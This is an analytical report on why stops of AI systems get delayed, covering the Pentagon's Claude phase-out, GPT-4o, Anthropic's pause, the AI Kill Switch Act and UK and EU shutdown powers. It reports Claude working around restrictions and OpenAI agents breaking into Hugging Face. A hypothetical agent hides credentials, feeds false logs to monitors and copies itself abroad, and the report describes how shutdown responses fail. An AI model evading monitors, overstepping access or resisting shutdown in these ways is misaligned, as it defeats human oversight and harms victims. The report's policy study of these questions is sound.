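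Paperwork accounts for some of the delay. The deadline slipped from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September because each new memo restarted the clock. The Air Force took until late May to issue an order less than a page long. By the time its research laboratory formally notified contractors, 132 of the 214 days had passed, although some contractors had heard earlier. Officials could presumably move faster in an emergency. Anthropic's lawsuits may also have given people a reason to wait, since agencies might have had to undo the removal if Anthropic won. An appeals court upheld the blacklisting only in late September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

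The Pentagon also allowed its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, to exempt critical work that had no viable alternative, even after the deadline, as Reuters reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). The units that depended most on Claude were therefore the most likely to keep it. This is sensible in a contract dispute, but if a model were dangerous, the same rule would protect the uses where a failure could do the most harm.

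*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that parts of the National Security Agency, which belongs to the defence department, lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 only in June. Anthropic had launched the model two weeks earlier, so some of the agency's staff had apparently started using a new Anthropic product more than three months after the order to give up the company's products.

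Defence start-ups moved faster. Soon after the ban, an investor in such companies said ten of them had backed off using Claude for defence work and were replacing it (Capital Brief, *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*). Most of the investor's companies had large defence contracts, so keeping Claude could have cost them more than dropping it.

The change may have done little harm. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that the transition had "been great" and that relying on a single model had been a mistake. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October that operations had not suffered. Both men had reasons to play down any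 problems, because Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and Palantir is a military contractor. The Pentagon also had other AI models, and doing the same work without any AI would probably have been much harder.

This case gives a rough idea of how long a large organisation may want before it gives up a system it relies on, though it was not a safety shutdown and can't show what the Pentagon would have done if Claude had been trying to escape. A system with the invented escape rate used earlier, 0.01 per day, would have about an 89 per cent chance of spreading beyond reach if it were left running for 220 days. At 0.001 per day, the chance would be about 20 per cent.

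### GPT-4o's withdrawal and return

The public can also make a company reluctant to stop a model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Many users protested. Some preferred GPT-4o's warmer manner, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers could have the model back, and the company soon restored it.

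OpenAI was replacing an old product with a new one, and software developers could use GPT-4o through a separate service throughout. Altman had no safety reason to refuse the protesters, so the reversal is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a model were dangerous.

The case better illustrates how a shutdown can fail at the last of its six steps, keeping the system stopped. Users brought GPT-4o back because they missed it, and the model did nothing to cause this. A company that had stopped a dangerous but well-loved model would face the same demand, and might find it hard to explain the danger to people who had only had pleasant conversations with the model.

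OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after giving two weeks' notice. Users had had six months to get used to its successors, and far fewer relied on it. The company said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. Some of them protested again, but OpenAI went ahead. A company can reduce resistance by withdrawing a model gradually, but it would not have time to do so in an emergency.

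An earlier decision about GPT-4o was closer to a safety stop. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter its users and encourage their doubts and anger. The company began restoring the previous version three days later. Users lost very little, because they had been using that version the week before. An organisation that keeps an earlier version ready can therefore stop a faulty one with much less disruption to users, provided the earlier version doesn't have the same fault.

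### Competition and the pace of development

Competition could discourage a company from switching off a model that its customers use, but the public argument in 2026 was mostly about how fast to build new models. These are separate decisions, since a developer can switch off a running model and keep training the next one. Slower development may give people more time to prepare safeguards, but it does not stop an existing model that is already doing harm.

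Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such promises made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Few developers have said so openly that competition affects their willingness to stop. But the change concerned future training and did not keep a dangerous system running.

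According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the underlying problem is that each company can slow its own work but not its rivals', so one that pauses alone could lose its position without making the world safer. Investment adds to the pressure to continue. They cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them with multi-year commitments.

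In September, Anthropic's chief executive nevertheless argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, quickly backed him. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed with the direction but said the details still needed work.

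In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing or forced to hold it back when they see signs of trouble. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. No incident prompted the delay, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

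Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, expect the delay to have a much smaller effect on when dangerous abilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median estimate of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the company loses only part of that time.

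AI models now help to develop their successors. As an experiment, Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Lifland estimates that waiting to use new models would slow progress more than delaying their training would.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
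|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, which Amodei proposes for all leading developers | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Both estimates assume that the wait stays in force throughout a period of very rapid progress, and Lifland stresses that the longer one is highly uncertain. The estimates also leave out what a developer does with the time. If Anthropic used its six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, that could matter more than the two or three days.

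The delay suggests that competition does not make every pause impossible. Anthropic paused during a close race, nine months after giving up its promise to do so. But the company chose the length of the delay itself, and may have paused only for as long as it thought it could without falling too far behind its competitors.

Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that people can build it safely and gain a great deal from it. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. But if negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without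 falling behind.

An agreement between companies could ease that pressure. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. If every company kept to the limits, none would gain by ignoring a warning.

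Such an agreement needs a measure that companies trust. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could comply with the limit while its models became more dangerous.

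### Stops that companies made at a cost

Anthropic has also halted models that customers were already using. In June 2026, days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it said it would disable both for everyone because the US government had imposed export controls on them (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026). The company was responding to an order, so the case is poor evidence of what it would do by choice.

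Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

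The suspension makes it harder to learn how models behave on the real internet, which developers need to know before releasing them. But paying customers lost nothing, so the suspension is a weak test of Vermeer's argument. It also came late, and the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". As in the summer's hacking incidents, Anthropic stopped readily once it understood the problem, but most of the delay came before then.

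In November 2026, several of Waymo's driverless taxis drove into a freeway construction closure in California, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and that the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo gave up rides it could sell to passengers, and it was the company's second such pause that year.

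The state's order applied only in California, so Cruise went further than it had to by stopping in other states too. It may have hoped to avoid bans there, in which case political pressure encouraged the stop. The protests over GPT-4o worked against a shutdown, because the protesters wanted the system back. Whether politics helps or hinders a shutdown depends on whether the people affected worry more about the danger or about losing the service.

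Waymo also kept its cars running on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week. It could confine the stop to freeways because the reported problem had occurred there. A company whose general-purpose model misbehaved might not be able to limit a stop in this way, and would then have to choose between losing much more business and leaving the model running.

### Whether a stop was warranted

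A delay counts as unwillingness only if a stop was warranted, and the three standards set out earlier give different answers for these cases.

| Case | Judgement of those responsible | Trigger agreed in advance | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's use of Claude | Warranted on paper | None known for the model's behaviour | The court ruling concerned the blacklisting |
| GPT-4o in August 2025 | Not warranted on safety grounds | None known | Unsettled, because lawsuits allege serious harm |
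| Anthropic's next model | A delay was warranted | Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause | None known |
| Anthropic's tests on the live internet | Warranted | None known | None known |
| Waymo's freeway rides | Warranted nationwide | None known | The regulator's order covered California |

#### The Pentagon's stated judgement

The Pentagon's seven-month delay looks like a serious case of unwillingness if its own words are taken literally. In a March memo, Davies wrote that adversaries could exploit weaknesses, with "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter", and she gave commanders 180 days.

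Officials probably did not believe the danger was so urgent. They had blacklisted Anthropic after failing to agree on a contract, and Davies left the phrase about an unacceptable supply chain risk out of her otherwise almost identical memo in April. By September, the commerce secretary suggested that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", while Michael still called the company a supply chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

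An analyst who relies on the judgement of the people in charge can therefore count false cases of unwillingness and miss real ones. Officials may exaggerate a danger to win a dispute, and a company may avoid recording one to escape blame. The analyst should check whether people acted as if they believed what they wrote. Here, the six months' notice suggests that the officials did not believe what they wrote.

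#### GPT-4o and later evidence of harm

OpenAI may have had good reason to withdraw GPT-4o apart from the one it acted on. Families began suing the company in late August 2025, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides. If an independent review found that OpenAI had strong evidence of such harm when it restored the model, restoring it could count as unwillingness under that standard. The reviewers would also have to consider whether better safeguards would have addressed the danger without withdrawing the model.

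#### Anthropic after its promise to pause

If a company commits in writing to pause at a certain point, outsiders can check whether its models have passed that point and whether it has stopped. Anthropic made such checks harder and left more to its own judgement when it dropped its unilateral commitments. In November it used that judgement to delay a training run, but if it had gone ahead, outsiders might never have known there was a decision to make.

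#### Waymo's overall safety record

In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If passengers who lost their freeway rides went by ordinary car instead, the pause might have led to more injuries than it prevented. But that average is a poor guide to how a car will behave at a closed road, and the pause gave Waymo time to look for a fix. Both California and the company decided that the specific fault mattered more than the average.

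None of these cases belongs in the loss-of-shutdown metric, because nobody permanently lost the power to stop a system. They are also a poor basis for estimating how often people hold back, because companies usually announce the stops they make, but a decision to keep a system running may never become public. Outsiders know that OpenAI's on-call staff advised against a stop on 27 June only because the agents later broke into Hugging Face and the company published an account.

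## Who can order a stop

When Waymo took its cars off the freeways, one company owned the cars, ran the software and made the decision. Many AI systems have no single owner. One company may train the model, another adapt it, a third own the building where it runs and a fourth supply the electricity. All of them may want the system stopped, yet each may need another to act first. This form of divided authority is the hardest to classify as inability or unwillingness, because nobody involved is reluctant in the ordinary sense.

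### Six responses and who controls them

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines whether US authorities could stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It describes six responses, escalating from monitoring to cutting the electricity. The last column below, which is not from the paper, shows how an analyst would probably classify each failure.

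| Response | Who controls it | Why it might fail | Probable class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | The developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough | Inability if nobody could have noticed, otherwise often error |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about | Inability |
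| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies run on computers the developer does not control | Inability for the developer, though others may be able to act |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or has lost control of its systems, and a court order takes time | Unwillingness if the operator refuses |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centre operators | Many companies must act, one missed connection is enough to defeat them, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested | Divided authority |
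| 6. Cut the grid supply | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the agent uses computers abroad | Inability |

The companies closest to the model control the first three responses. After that, stopping the system depends on people who may never have heard of it. *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers from a Georgetown University research centre, also points out that the party with technical control over a stop may not be the system's developer or owner (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji).

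Colgan and colleagues would turn to the electricity supply only after the earlier responses had failed, and they give four ways those responses could fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons. It may be unable to act because the system is operating autonomously. The system may be compromised, so that its credentials and monitoring work against the people trying to stop it. Or the people involved may not agree quickly enough that the system is out of control.

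A delay in ordering a stop is a case of divided authority if everyone accepts that the system should stop but each waits for someone else to declare an emergency. The delay is an error if they disagree in good faith about what the evidence means.

A capable AI system could also cause all four failures itself, by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people who would order the shutdown. If each of the six responses failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all six would fail together once in a million attempts. The true rate could be much higher if one system were working to defeat them all.

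### A licensed model on rented servers

Colgan and colleagues give a hypothetical example. A mid-sized firm licenses a model whose weights the developer has not made public, trains it further for commercial hacking work, and runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the agent or the hardware, so the developer cannot shut the agent down.

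Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a complete list of them to revoke. It starts to extract payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm's own monitoring shows nothing unusual because the agent feeds it false logs.

The firm could switch the agent off but does not know it should. The data centre's operator could switch off the servers, but it sees only a customer who pays the bills. The victims may know something is attacking them, but they do not control the machines.

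As long as nobody could have noticed the attack, the case is one of inability. Suppose a hospital then traces the attack to the building and sends the operator convincing evidence. An effective stop is now available. If the operator waits for a court order because its customer might sue, and the agent copies itself abroad in the meantime, the loss counts as unwillingness caused by divided authority. The operator's caution would be understandable, since acting on a false complaint could shut down an innocent business.

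According to Feldgoise and colleagues, an official who wanted to intervene would have to find out where the incident came from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controlled that measure and how to contact them. In this case, the official would have to contact a landlord that neither built nor ran the agent.

### Cutting the electricity

If the companies do not act, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system fast enough.

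Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026), an account of the white paper, explains that US grid rules do not provide for the sudden, urgent disconnection of an industrial site. The rules also do not account for the possibility that a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but by then the agent could have copied itself elsewhere.

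The federal government has emergency powers over electricity, but it has recently used them to keep power stations open, which sets no precedent for disconnecting a customer. *The President and the Power Grid*, an essay in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes how President Trump directed the Department of Energy to use powers designed for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants.

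Colgan and colleagues limit their conclusion to a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. If civilisation were at risk, they expect that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. They also accept that cutting the power would probably not work against an agent that can move to other computers before anyone issues the order. A better law would help only in the cases between these extremes, which may be the most likely.

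### The shutdown that Washington obtained in June

The US government has already forced a developer to take AI models offline without cutting off the electricity. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

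According to Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, the department had learned of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak would have let people use Fable 5 to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other companies' models could do the same. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after negotiations.

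This was the first time the government had enforced export controls against a model already in use, and the law does not settle whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, as Small Wars Journal (2026) notes. The shutdown was quick because Anthropic complied. A developer that refused could have challenged the order in court while its model kept running.

The episode also left no rule for judging later shutdowns, because nobody published a standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government. Maldonado reports that officials presented their evidence verbally and that the two sides settled through private letters. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration had still not released its wider framework for AI models in October, so it was unclear which models the framework covered.

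Other existing powers are not well suited to ordering a stop. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a legal memo, lists export controls and the Defense Production Act among the most promising, but concludes that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct private industry for national defence. An article in Lawfare, which covers national security law, notes that Congress designed the Act's main powers of compulsion for steel mills and tank factories.

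### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, would give the secretary of homeland security a clear power to order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

#### Who would have to comply

Lieu's published draft covers a company that operates a powerful AI system or a product built on one, offers the technology to others through an online service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. A system qualifies as powerful if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The online-service condition probably explains why Lieu says the bill would not affect open-weight models.

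If the revenue condition applies to each model separately, the law would not cover a new model until the year after it had earned $500 million. Fable 5, for example, launched in June 2026 and so earned nothing in 2025. The secretary could close this gap when updating the definitions, which the bill requires every year.

#### What would trigger an order

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary would have to issue rules requiring companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. Companies would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it.

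Any of four events would count as a covered incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

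Only the second event requires any harm. The bill therefore resembles core damage frequency, since officials could act on a dangerous condition before anyone gets hurt. But the secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that an incident had occurred, not merely because one seemed likely. The jailbreak behind the June shutdown would probably not have qualified, because the concern was what people might do with the model.

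#### How an order would work

The secretary would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, then order action proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users how the order affected them, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check the company's compliance, for example by inspecting the site.

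A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force while the request was pending. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

The bill addresses both inability and unwillingness:

| Provision | Mainly addresses | How it would help |
|---|---|---|
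| Duty to keep a shutdown capability | Inability | A working switch exists before an emergency |
| Inspection after an order | Inability | Officials can find out if the system is still running |
| Power to order a shutdown | Unwillingness | The company no longer decides alone |
| Daily penalties | Unwillingness | Refusing becomes expensive |
| Possible rules on switching to a backup or an earlier version | Unwillingness | A shutdown does less harm to people who rely on the system |

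The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The department would have to offer a hearing before imposing a penalty. The higher penalty comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that took in more than this from a model would lose more revenue by halting it than it would pay for refusing. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue, and a court order might be harder to treat as a business expense.

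#### Where the bill would fall short

An emergency order would bind only companies that the bill covers. In the invented case from Brown, the firm running the agent probably earns far less than $500 million from it, and the data centre's operator only rents out capacity. The developer might be covered, but it has no control over the agent. The secretary could therefore have authority over the one company unable to comply. The rules might prevent this by requiring developers to keep a way of stopping licensed copies, but the draft does not specify whether a modified copy still counts as the developer's technology.

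Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. The criticism is only partly true of this bill, which requires a working switch, but it is fair once a system is running on somebody else's machines.

The bill might not apply to the incident that prompted it. Its definition of a covered incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began during such a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents reached another company's servers, because the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the draft does not define "other structured testing", and an unreleased model may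 also fall outside the bill because the company does not offer it to others.

In late November 2026 the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January.

### Britain's rejection of a shutdown power

British politicians debated a similar power in September. Members of the House of Lords asked the government for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). Lord Clement-Jones argued that regulators had no flexible way to disconnect a rogue system, physically or digitally. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, later supported a similar proposal in the House of Commons, according to the Russian-language report *Лондон против экстренного рубильника для ИИ* (hronika.info,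 2026).

The UK government rejected the idea of an AI kill switch on 11 September. *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that the Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". According to a BBC report summarised in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere or if someone abroad developed a similar one.

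This is an argument from inability. If an agent running on American servers were attacking British hospitals, an order blocking use of the model in Britain would not stop the agent. If no effective way to stop an agent exists, a new law cannot create one.

The argument is weaker when the system runs in a British data centre. A minister with the power to close the site could then stop the system. Otherwise, the minister might have to rely on the operator to cooperate. The argument is also weaker when the danger comes from how British organisations use a model. If a foreign model were giving British hospitals dangerous advice, blocking it in Britain would protect their patients even if it stayed available elsewhere.

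The June shutdown showed how much Britain depends on decisions made abroad. Fable 5 had users in British hospitals, businesses and research at the time, as members of Parliament pointed out, according to Maldonado. A national shutdown power would not reduce that dependence. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the view that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

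In mid-October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it a different power. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions if they did not comply. A developer could count as a critical supplier under the bill if, for example, an energy company used its model.

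These powers would help officials notice a problem and press a company to deal with it, but as Smith describes them, they do not include ordering a shutdown. Smith objects that the government proposed the clause so late that Parliament would have only one real chance to scrutinise it, on 26 October. Smith also objects that Britain relies on American and Chinese models, and cites research that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. If ministers feared losing access to new models, they might hesitate to use even a power they had.

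The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that nations must unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). His call for unity fits the government's view that one country acting alone can do little, but it does not establish who would order a stop to a system running in Britain.

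### The European Commission's powers

The EU has gone further than Britain. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the EU market, as The Next Web reported that month. It can also fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that ignores the request risks a fine.

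The fines mainly address unwillingness. They grow with a company's turnover, unlike the American bill's fixed daily maximum, so even the largest developers would notice them. But withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop it from running elsewhere. The British government gave the same limit as its reason for not acting.

The procedure also seems better suited to a risk that develops over months than to one that must be stopped within a few hours. The Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before asking for a measure. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue this exemption covers tests like OpenAI's, so European law may have a similar gap to the American bill.

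### How to classify missing legal authority

Suppose an official knows that an AI system is dangerous and wants it stopped, but has no legal power to order a stop. If the system then escapes, an analyst has to decide whether to count the loss as inability, unwillingness or something else.

The argument for inability is that the official has no way to stop the AI within the stop window. A utility would probably ignore an unlawful order, and no parliament can pass a law in a few hours. The judges in the Gaddafi case reasoned similarly. They found Libya unable to try him partly because Libyan law did not allow a trial in his absence, and they did not ask whether Libya could have changed that law.

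The argument for treating an official's lack of legal power as unwillingness is that someone can still switch the machine off. Somebody usually has the legal right to do so, such as the company that runs the agent or the operator of the data centre, but the official cannot make them. Colgan and colleagues also expect legal obstacles to give way in a grave enough emergency, whereas greater determination does not make hidden copies disappear. The remedy is political rather than technical, because it requires a decision to give someone the necessary power.

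There is also a case for treating gaps in the law as a separate class. Calling the official unwilling sounds like an accusation against someone who did everything the law allowed. These gaps are also easier to study than motives, because lawyers can find them in advance by reading statutes. And a new law can close a gap on a known date, so analysts could compare the number of failures before and after.

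But a separate class would give companies an excuse. A data centre operator that wanted to keep a customer could say that nobody had ordered it to act, and an analyst might then blame the law for a commercial decision. Permanent losses are also likely to be so rare that dividing them three ways would leave very few in each class.

Missing legal authority therefore fits best within unwillingness, as a form of divided authority, but analysts should record it on a separate line of that figure. The Gaddafi ruling does not rule this out, because it concerned only what one government could do. Analysts should first check whether anyone with the legal right to stop the system knew enough to act. If the data centre's operator had good evidence and waited, its decision was the cause. If the operator could not be reached and the officials who knew of the danger had no power to intervene, the missing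 authority was the cause. If even a lawful order would have come too late or failed to reach copies abroad, the case counts as inability.

Whether a failure to shut down an AI counts as inability or unwillingness depends on whose power the metric covers. If an agent on American servers attacks Britain and the US government declines to act, the failure would count as inability in a metric of Britain's power, but as unwillingness in a worldwide one.

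Governments can look for gaps in their authority before an emergency. In an exercise, officials could choose a real data centre and ask its operator, its network suppliers, the utility and a judge what each would need before acting and how long that would take. If a court order took five days and the AI agent in the exercise could escape in two, the government would know it needed a faster legal route.

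## Delayed stops in other industries

Few people have yet had to choose between stopping a dangerous AI system and keeping something valuable. Nuclear operators, oil platform managers and bank regulators have faced such choices for decades, and official inquiries have reconstructed some of their decisions almost minute by minute. The stop in these cases can be a switch or another costly action that would halt the accident, such as pumping seawater into a reactor and permanently ruining it.

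### Waiting for a cheaper fix at Davis-Besse

At 1:35 a.m. on 9 June 1985, a pump supplying water to the steam generators failed at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The reactor shut down automatically 30 seconds later, but a reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, and the steam generators have to remove that heat. Within minutes, equipment faults and an operator's mistake had cut off all water to the steam generators.

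The operators could still cool the core by feed and bleed, which works without the steam generators, but this would release radioactive coolant inside the containment building and close the plant for days of cleaning. The NRC's official inquiry, *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985), used plant records and interviews to establish what happened next.

| Time (a.m.) | Event |
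|---|---|
| 1:41 | An operator presses the wrong two buttons and isolates both steam generators, and both backup pumps then fail |
| 1:44 | The operators run out of options in the control room and send staff to restart equipment by hand |
| 1:48:51 | Both generators now count as dry, so the emergency procedure requires feed and bleed |
| 1:51:30 | A small electric pump starts to supply one generator |
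| 1:53 to 1:55 | Staff get both backup pumps working |

The shift supervisor had the authority to start feed and bleed. One of his operators suggested it twice, and the operations superintendent told him by telephone to prepare for it if a backup pump was not working within a minute. He waited, and the water came back less than three minutes after the procedure had required him to start feed and bleed.

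He told the inquiry that feed and bleed was "a pretty drastic step" and that he had not wanted to take it prematurely. The NRC attributed the delay to his belief that the water was about to return and his reluctance to release coolant into the containment building. But he also did not know that the procedure's conditions had been met. A generator counted as dry below 8 inches of water, and nobody could read that level accurately on a gauge marked from 0 to 250 inches. The computer display that should have shown the trend was out of order.

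If the core had melted, an analyst would have struggled to tell whether unwillingness or error was the cause. The supervisor was reluctant, but clearer instruments might have made him act. He said he would have started feed and bleed if necessary, and his simulator training had given him confidence in the method.

The wait did no harm, but that depended on some luck. Staff and managers believed they could wait about 30 minutes before acting to keep the core covered with water. According to the reactor manufacturer's calculations, feed and bleed begun at 30 minutes would keep the core covered only if the small electric pump was also running. The plant had disconnected that pump in January, and restoring it meant opening four valves and replacing fuses at different places in the plant. The assistant shift supervisor did this in about four minutes, while other operators had needed 15 to 20 when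 they walked through the job.

The calculations assumed somewhat worse conditions than the crew faced, so the real margin may have been wider. Even so, the supervisor was waiting for equipment that might not have come back, and the same equipment determined how long he could safely wait. The NRC warned that operators at other plants might also delay while they looked for less severe alternatives, and recommended precise instructions for any action with a high economic cost.

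### The platforms connected to Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, an explosion started a fire on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. The disaster killed 167 people. A control room operator on Piper pressed the emergency stop immediately, which shut down the platform's own production. But two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, kept pumping oil toward shore through a pipeline that joined Piper's.

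A valve on Piper's export line had apparently failed to close tightly, so oil from the other platforms, Tartan and Claymore, flowed backwards into the fire. According to Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha*, which is based on the public inquiry, the first explosion came at about 22:00, Tartan began to shut down its oil at about 22:40, and Claymore did so at about 23:00. The Lloyd's Market Association (2025) similarly puts Claymore's delay at 55 minutes.

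Each platform had a manager who could have stopped production sooner. Since 1971, British law had required every offshore installation to have a manager in charge, after an inquiry into the collapse of another rig recommended that somebody on board have unquestioned authority. Both managers learned of the fire shortly before 22:20 but chose to wait for orders from shore.

The Maritime Executive's *July 6 1988 The Piper Alpha Disaster* attributes the delay in shutting down to the cost, because production would have taken several days to restart. Piper Alpha alone had produced oil worth $5 million a day at its peak in 1979, according to a speaker at a National Academies workshop. Macleod and Richardson instead attribute the delay to the loss of communications with Piper caused by the first explosion.

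Both explanations can be partly right. Lost communications help explain why the managers did not act in the first 20 minutes. They explain less well the next 20 minutes on Tartan and 40 on Claymore, when the managers knew that Piper was burning, though they may not have known that their own oil was feeding the fire.

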